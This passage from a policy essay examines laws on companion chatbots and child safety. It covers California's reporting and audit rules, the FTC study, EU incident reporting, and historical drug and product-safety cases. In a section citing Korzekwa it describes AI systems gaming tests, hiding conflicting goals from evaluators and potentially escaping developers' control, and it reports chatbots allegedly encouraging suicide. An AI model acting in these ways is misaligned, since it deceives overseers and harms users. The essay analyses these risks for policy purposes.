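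Suppose a company reports 50,000 referrals. That is one for every 20 users if it has a million users, and one for every 2,000 if it has 100 million. The company may have referred 50,000 people once each or 5,000 people ten times each. It is also unclear whether the company should count referrals only in California or everywhere. The company's report doesn't show how many people called a helpline, how many referrals were false alarms, or whether anyone died.

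The number of missed cases matters even more. In the Singapore test, general-purpose chatbots made crisis referrals in 82.9% of cases and companion apps in 5.4%. If two companies with these rates each had 60,000 conversations with users in danger, the first would report about 49,700 referrals and the second about 3,200. The second would appear to have far fewer users in crisis, although it had made no referral in about 56,800 conversations.

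A change from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the company's total rises from 50,000 to 80,000. Its software may have improved from detecting 50% of 100,000 crises to detecting 80% of them. Or it may still detect 50%, while the number of crises has risen to 160,000. The total would also rise by 60% if the company had 60% more users and the new ones were like the old ones. A fall could mean that users are doing better, or that the company has made its detector less sensitive, which would make the product more dangerous even though the reported total looked better.

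Disclosing the number of users and the number of different people referred would solve part of the problem. Estimating missed cases is harder. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis, reviewers would have to read 30,000 chosen at random to find about three. A large company could afford this, but strangers would be reading thousands of private conversations that had nothing to do with suicide. It would be less intrusive to run every chatbot through the same simulated conversations and publish the share in which it made a referral.

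California's AB 1988, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would produce a more informative count. As introduced in April 2026, the bill would require a chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible crisis message in 72 hours. The chatbot could resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. Companies would report on these pauses each year. The human reviews would make false alarms easier to identify, but the count would still omit crises that the software missed.

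SB 243 requires chatbot companies to publish a crisis protocol and file an annual report that gives only a total. It does not require them to tell the state that a user has died, but carmakers must report individual crashes involving automation to the federal government within days. Rauh and colleagues cite SB 243 as an example of a law that requires companies to report incidents, though the section they cite covers only the protocol and its publication.

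### Risk assessments and audits

Under Adam's Law, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The company must describe its methods, identify any outside experts it consulted and, if it relied only on public tests, explain why. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

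This is more than Fisher-Price had to do before it sold the Rock 'n Play, and it would at least expose a company that had run no tests. But a test before launch is unlikely to detect a rare harm, and the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. An earlier draft of the law also required companies to assess how likely each harm was, but the final law requires only the results of "any evaluation".

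The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released later. After that, a company must have an audit every two years and before any major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

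The law has two versions of the audit section, and the choice between them depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. In both versions, the company sends a summary of the audit to the attorney general within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

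Earlier drafts of the law were more open. One required the auditor to send the report directly to the attorney general, who would publish an annual overview. Another, described in a California Legislature analysis, had the attorney general set up a process for qualified researchers, but the final law doesn't include it. Companies have a fair reason to protect trade secrets and children's conversations, but because the company now writes both summaries, an official will usually see the company's account of the audit before the audit itself, and may never see the audit.

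Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Companion apps were together on track to earn about $120 million in 2025, according to an article that Rauh and colleagues cite, so unless their revenue grows enormously, most companies that sell only companion apps will avoid audits for years. OpenAI and Google earn too much to be exempt, although general-purpose chatbots did much better than companion apps in the Singapore test. The exemption spares small firms a real expense, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger its product poses to each child who uses it.

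Auditors will also mainly check whether a company has followed its policies, which doesn't establish whether children are safe. An internal audit of the cargo ship Danio found nothing wrong three weeks before the ship ran aground with its watch alarm switched off. California's law requires auditors to describe the evidence that each safeguard works, so these audits should do better than the Danio's if auditors examine that evidence closely.

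Adam's Law also requires companies to let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a complaint channel by January 2028. But companies don't have to pass on the reports they receive. If a family reports a death only to the company, the case may remain unknown to everyone else.

### The federal study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, can ask for much more than California does. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots and children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The section 6(b) that kept the CPSC from naming the Rock 'n Play is part of a different law.

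The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, design their characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. In a separate statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak raised the possibility that employees had warned their employers that the companies were not doing enough to protect young users. Such warnings would be valuable evidence, as the notes of Fisher-Price's safety committee were, but none of California's reporting fields would reveal them.

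The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that by June 2026 the companies were cooperating and data had begun to arrive. He expected to publish a report in 2027, although he said these studies usually take about five years. He had kept the list of companies short to save time, so the study leaves out most of the small companion apps, including the five that Rauh and colleagues examined.

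Ferguson said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases, and hoped the report would help lawmakers who had been relying on anecdotes. Studying the market first is sensible because lawsuits are a biased sample of what chatbots do. But families had already filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases, and millions of children will have used chatbots by the time the report appears.

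CBS News reports that the FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential AI risks (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Washenko (2026) reported in October that the agency was looking into possible harm to consumers (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Neither the study nor the investigation seems to have produced public findings yet.

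### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring reports of individual deaths. Under the Act, serious incidents include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health. Two groups of companies must report such incidents.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's power to fine them was due to begin a year later. The reporting duty could apply to a suicide linked to ChatGPT, but it falls on the company that makes the model. If a companion app is built on a small open model, there may be no one who has to report an incident.

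The other group is providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 if someone has died. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. The Act does not list companion chatbots as high-risk, so the date makes little difference to them. Rauh and colleagues want the EU to add them to the list.

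Even then, a provider would not have to report a death until it had established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This resembles section 15(b), under which Fisher-Price could report deaths while denying that its sleeper had caused them. A company that was unsure why a user died, or never learned of the death, would not have to report it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

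The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that notices to consumers rarely achieve their purpose. A notice helps only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people skip notices, and those who try to read them soon face too many. A warning that would be useful on its own gets lost among privacy policies, cookie banners and terms of service.

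Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why lawmakers keep requiring notices anyway. Disclosure looks cheap, appeals both to people who favour regulation and to people who dislike it, and lets a legislature respond to a scandal without banning anything. It can then take the place of a rule that would do more. SB 243 fits this account, since lawmakers removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits but kept the notices.

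Some critics of stricter rules still support disclosure. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of age checks and bans. Ambrose worries that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and does little for children. Because the proposal includes safeguards as well as transparency, it doesn't depend on users reading notices.

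The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that their criticism applies much less to information for regulators and researchers. A report to officials can work if one person with the power to act reads it and compares it with other reports, while a notice to users has to change the behaviour of millions of busy people. The reporter who found the Rock 'n Play deaths needed only the CPSC's records with the product names attached. Crash reports likewise helped the federal car-safety agency see a pattern in Tesla's collisions that no individual driver could have seen.

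Disclosure to officials can fail too. CPSC staff had Fisher-Price's full report on the sleeper deaths for over a year before the agency named the product. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive far less information, and SB 243 gives it no explicit power to ask for more. But more detailed reports may require companies to monitor and store more of what users write about their mental health. The office could still learn a lot from totals and test results without receiving any conversations.

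### The free-speech objection

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply much stricter tests to other compelled statements. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law requiring pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post notices about state services.

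A notice that a chatbot is AI should pass the easier test, because it is true and hardly anyone disputes it. The warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is easier to challenge, because companies could argue that it forces them to express the state's opinion of their product while the evidence is still uncertain. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in November 2025 and blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to show young users notices about the effects on their health.

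No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the disclosure rules for companion chatbots are constitutional. The judge in Megan Garcia's case was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but that decision wouldn't settle the question, because a notice or a safety policy is a statement by the company whether or not the chatbot's replies count as speech.

Courts may be more likely to block requirements for risk assessments than requirements for notices. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online companies assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions on a controversial subject and pushed them to censor content for the state. A month later it ruled against a law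 that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

California can argue that Adam's Law is different because it covers product design, privacy and physical harm as well as content. The law also requires companies to describe tests they have run, which is closer to stating facts than predicting harm would be. But a chatbot acts mainly through words, so a company can reply that assessing its design means assessing its speech. A requirement to report counts of users, referrals and known deaths would be easier to defend, because a company can meet it without expressing an opinion about its product.

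## Should rules wait for deaths?

Adam's Law, the pool-drain law and the CPSC's generator rule all came after people had died. Most of the duties in Adam's Law begin in July 2027, a little over two years after Adam Raine's death, which is fast for product safety. Congress passed the pool-drain law 33 years after a child in California died in a drain, and the CPSC began work on the generator rule in 2006 and has not finished it.

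### Why rules tend to follow deaths

Most people gain very little from a rule against a rare hazard. Window-blind cords kill about eight young children a year. If preventing a death is worth $13.7 million, the figure CPSC staff used for generators, preventing all eight would be worth about $110 million a year, or less than a dollar per American household. Few people would write to Congress over that amount, but a manufacturer that has to redesign its blinds may have to spend millions, so it has good reason to hire a lobbyist.

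Chatbot companies have the same incentive. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. The article also features Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A bereaved parent can offset some of a company's advantage, because voters and reporters remember a child's name better than a rate per 100,000. Graeme Baker, Grant De Patie and Adam Raine all have laws named after them.

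The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", such as oil spills, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. Deaths from a hidden product hazard usually don't qualify, because people may never connect eight deaths in eight towns over a year. A single well-publicised death has to draw attention to the hazard instead.

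That attention doesn't last, so advocates with a proposal ready have an advantage. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) describes how advocates present policies they already favoured as the solution to the new problem. For example, the makers of vacuum-release devices already had a product to sell when Congress began considering pool drain safety.

Disasters do not always lead to rules, though. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) draw on case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. According to a summary of their book, *Policy Shock*, the responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to new regulators and tighter standards. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy brought little regulatory change, while Congress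 created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) adds that close elections and a bank merger have also set off major financial laws, and that it is almost impossible to predict which events will do so.

### What the regulated cases leave out

Balleisen and colleagues chose disasters that were usually followed by some change, because they wanted to know how the change happened. Their sample therefore can't show how often a disaster leads to a rule. Pool drains, refrigerators and infant sleepers can't show this either, since all three ended in federal rules. Generators and custom blinds are only partial exceptions, because the CPSC tried to regulate both.

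Suppose 200 products each kill a few people a year, and 20 of them eventually get a rule. Of those 20, 12 had a well-known victim. This alone doesn't show that a well-known victim helps bring about a rule, because the other 180 products may have had one just as often. If 108 of the 180 had one, the share is 60% in both groups and the victim made no difference. If only 18 of the 180 had one, products with a well-known victim got a rule 40% of the time (12 of 30), compared with about 5% for the rest (8 of 170).

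A fairer study would choose its products before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could list every product with at least five reported deaths in, say, 2000 and follow them all for twenty years. They would need to track deaths from the unregulated products too, because deaths can fall without a rule, as drain deaths did before 2007. The list might well include table saws, for which the CPSC withdrew a proposed rule in 2025.

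Even this study would miss rules that came before any deaths, because there would be no deaths to count whether the rule worked or was unnecessary. Comparing countries would help. Canada kept Fisher-Price from selling the Rock 'n Play as a sleeper while the United States allowed it, so researchers could compare infant deaths in the product, adjusting for the number sold in each country.

### The case for waiting

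Waiting can produce a better rule. In 2016 the CPSC proposed to limit generators' emissions but left out automatic shutoffs, which it added in 2023. Lawmakers who act early may also choose a measure because it is familiar. Ambrose argues that many chatbot bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media, where they have not worked well.

Romano mainly worries about laws that legislators pass in a hurry after a financial crisis. Legislators feel they must act before anyone understands the causes, so they turn to old proposals. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, required independent audit committees and limited the other services auditors could sell. Romano found little evidence, from before or after the law passed, that such measures improve companies' performance or prevent audit failures. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called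 for 400 new regulations and 87 studies, and within a year agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that delegating so much to agencies suits legislators, who can take credit if a rule works and blame the agency if it doesn't.

Mistakes in crisis laws also last. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes–Oxley's audit requirements. Romano therefore wants such laws to expire unless lawmakers renew them, and regulators to be able to grant waivers and run small experiments.

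Romano chose three sets of financial rules that she considered mostly misguided, so her sample is also biased, in the opposite direction. Her argument also doesn't support waiting for deaths, because if legislators pay attention only after a disaster, waiting for one creates the conditions she warns about. It supports either acting earlier, while things are calm, or waiting longer, until investigators know what went wrong.

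The case for waiting depends on whether lawmakers can change an early rule later. Suppose a rule made now would prevent half of a product's deaths, and a rule made in seven years would prevent 80%. If the product would otherwise cause the same number of deaths each year, then over 30 years the early rule would prevent 15 years' worth of deaths (0.5 × 30) and the later one 18.4 (0.8 × 23). Waiting is therefore better if the early rule can never change. But if lawmakers can replace the early rule with the better one after seven years, acting now would prevent 21.9 years' worth (0.5 × 7 + 0.8 × 23).

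California can revise a chatbot rule quickly. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaces the break reminders for minors, about eight months after the reminders took effect. Congress is slower and still hasn't repealed the Refrigerator Safety Act. The calculation also depends on the better rule arriving on time, and the generator rule has not arrived on time.

### The case for acting first

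One reason to regulate before anyone dies is that lawmakers can repeal a bad rule, but nobody can undo a death. This argument has limits, because a rule can also lead to deaths. If a ban on companion features takes away the only thing an isolated teenager talks to, that harm may also be irreversible.

A better reason to regulate early is that software spreads quickly. Doctors took about four years to trace birth defects to thalidomide. ChatGPT reached more than 900 million weekly users in a little over three years. If a regulator takes as long as those doctors did to notice a problem with a chatbot, a large part of the world will already be using it.

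Companies also hold much of the evidence, as Fisher-Price did about its sleeper and OpenAI allegedly did about Adam Raine. If officials wait for public evidence, a company can delay them by not disclosing what it knows. This supports requiring reports early more than it supports requiring a particular design, because a reporting duty is easy to change if it proves useless.

The value of waiting depends on what regulators would learn from the deaths. Australian and British critics didn't need a count of deaths to object to the Rock 'n Play, and nobody needed a death to know that a chatbot shouldn't help a teenager hide his suicide plans. It is much less certain that a one-hour limit on sessions protects anyone, but a randomised trial could settle that without more deaths.

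### What happened with drugs

In 1937 American companies could sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. That summer a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance before sending out 633 shipments.

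The first shipments left in early September. By 11 October doctors in Tulsa had reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the legal power to seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). At that rate, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000.

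A bill to replace the old drug law had stalled in Congress. One mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death and asked him to prevent such sales. The public outcry helped the bill pass in 1938, with an added section requiring companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. This partly supports waiting, because the earlier bill might not have kept the elixir off the market. But Congress needed the deaths mainly to win votes, since medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it.

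Thalidomide then became a rough test of acting early under the 1938 law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. The FDA tied only 17 malformed births in the United States to thalidomide, compared with thousands abroad. Luck played a part, since a company could sell a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also says the company had sent thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge. About 20,000 patients took it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

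Congress strengthened the law again in October 1962, and this time the process looked much as Romano would expect. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and misleading advertising. After the news about thalidomide, he added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed the bill unanimously. By then the bill had lost most of its measures on price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

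The amendments required companies to prove that a drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other changes did address what had gone wrong, by requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to report serious side effects afterwards.

The new trials required for advance approval were expensive, which left some drugs "orphaned", with no company willing to develop them. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that locked drug companies into animal testing, and points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. This is a fair criticism of relying on those animals, but animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous.

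Similar approval for chatbots would catch only the more obvious dangers. A trial of a few thousand people can detect a poison like the elixir, but not a small rise in suicides. AI companies also change their models far more often than drug companies change their pills, and each change could make the last trial's results out of date.

### Arguments about AI in particular

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that governments should prepare for rare, very large harms from AI before they happen. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt doubts that companies will prevent such events on their own, because they are racing one another and most of the harm would fall on the rest of society.

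Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should:

- anticipate large-scale harm
- use several kinds of rules and regulators, so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest
- choose methods that still work as AI becomes more capable and more common
- keep testing new methods
- give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits

Kolt accepts some risk, since people also lose out when they can't use a helpful technology. For dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, Kolt turns to maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This offers little help with chatbots, because the worst outcome for a user is death under either loose or strict rules. A chatbot could encourage a suicide under loose rules, and somebody with no one else to talk to could die under strict ones. Researchers can also estimate some of these risks, so the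 condition for using maximin is only partly met.

Kolt's idea of testing rules is more useful here. In one example, a regulator pays people to find faults in AI systems, varies the rewards at random, and then plants faults to see whether anyone reports them. A state could likewise plant simulated users in crisis to check whether a company's monitoring detects them.

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticises proposals in which a company builds an AI system, tests it, and releases it if it passes. This works only if tests predict how the system will behave after release, and if the system can't do much harm before then. Korzekwa thinks advanced AI fails both conditions. An AI may learn a trick that works only in testing, like a simulated robot that put its hand between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. An AI whose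 goals conflict with people's would have a reason to hide them during tests. And a sufficiently capable system might escape from its developer's computers before release, with catastrophic results.

The model Korzekwa describes is closer to drug approval than to the CPSC's usual approach. An agency that waits for injuries from products on sale would be even less suitable if dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe during development. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety could still be part of a good system.

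The argument about escape has little bearing on the deaths described in the lawsuits, because those chatbots allegedly harmed people through ordinary conversations after release. The argument about unreliable tests does apply to them, even without hidden goals. GPT-4o handled single questions about self-harm better than long exchanges, so it could pass the easier test without trying to deceive anyone. Product-safety rules are therefore a reasonable starting point for companion chatbots, even if they are inadequate for systems that could escape human control.

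The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely more on lawsuits. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argues that companies should pay for the harm their most dangerous AI systems cause even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability. Companies would then have a reason to look for dangers from the start, and the government wouldn't need to know which precautions work.

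A company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. On average, the first risk amounts to 100 deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per death, the total is about $81 billion, which courts would spread across the smaller cases that people can bring. Insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. Current law is a serious obstacle because it generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits their size.

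Lawsuits are less reliable when a product rarely causes a harm that often has other causes. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' suicide rate by 1%. For a typical user who dies by suicide, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is about 1%. A plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so the company might pay nothing for hundreds of deaths. The families with the best chance of winning are those who find damning conversations, as the Raines say they did. If only one in 16 families harmed by the chatbot finds such conversations, damages would have to be 16 times the actual loss to give the company the right incentive.

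Weil accepts that specific safety rules can help, but wants any new law to state that following them doesn't protect a company from being sued. Such a provision would suit chatbots, since a company could show users a required reminder every three hours and still sell a dangerous product.

### Who could act in the United States

A talking teddy bear is clearly an "article", so the CPSC has authority over it. The agency's toy standard deals with physical dangers such as small parts and batteries, but its founding act defines risk of injury to include death and illness, and doesn't require a physical part to cause them. If a bear told a four-year-old where to find matches and how to light them, the CPSC could argue that the toy was hazardous. The manufacturer would probably answer that the danger came from speech.

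The agency would find it harder to regulate a chatbot on a website, because "article" ordinarily suggests a physical object and the ruling in Megan Garcia's case doesn't settle the question. Federal courts also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024. The commission has been withdrawing rules, so it seems unlikely to try, though Congress could resolve the issue by amending the definition.

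The FTC doesn't face this difficulty, because its powers cover services as well as objects. Besides deception, it can act against "unfair" practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A hidden hazard fits this description well, since people can't avoid a danger they don't know about. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone dies, although a company could dispute whether a very rare harm is likely. The FTC also enforces the federal law on children's online privacy, which can apply to a toy that records a child's voice. Its chairman wants to finish studying chatbots first.

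Congress is considering several bills. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026 by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive features and chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed federal chatbot rules on children's safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another bipartisan bill would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce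 bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). None of these seems to have become law by early December.

Some federal politicians have tried to override the states' AI laws. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were seeking support for a ban on enforcing them (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. His order also asked for federal legislation to override them, except on child safety. The privacy group EPIC has since opposed each of these efforts, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). An executive order can't override state law by itself, but Congress can, and so can a federal regulation that Congress has authorised.

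In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the affected laws are those related to AI development. A requirement for break reminders would probably survive because it concerns how people use a chatbot. New York's ban on flattery is less certain to survive, because a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal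 standard is possible.

A single national rule would be easier for companies, especially small ones, to follow. But differences between states could show which rules work. From 2027 California will limit children's time with chatbots, while New York will ban companion features and set no time limit. Suicides are too rare for a useful comparison, but if companies released figures for each state, researchers could compare how long teenagers chat and how often they write about harming themselves.
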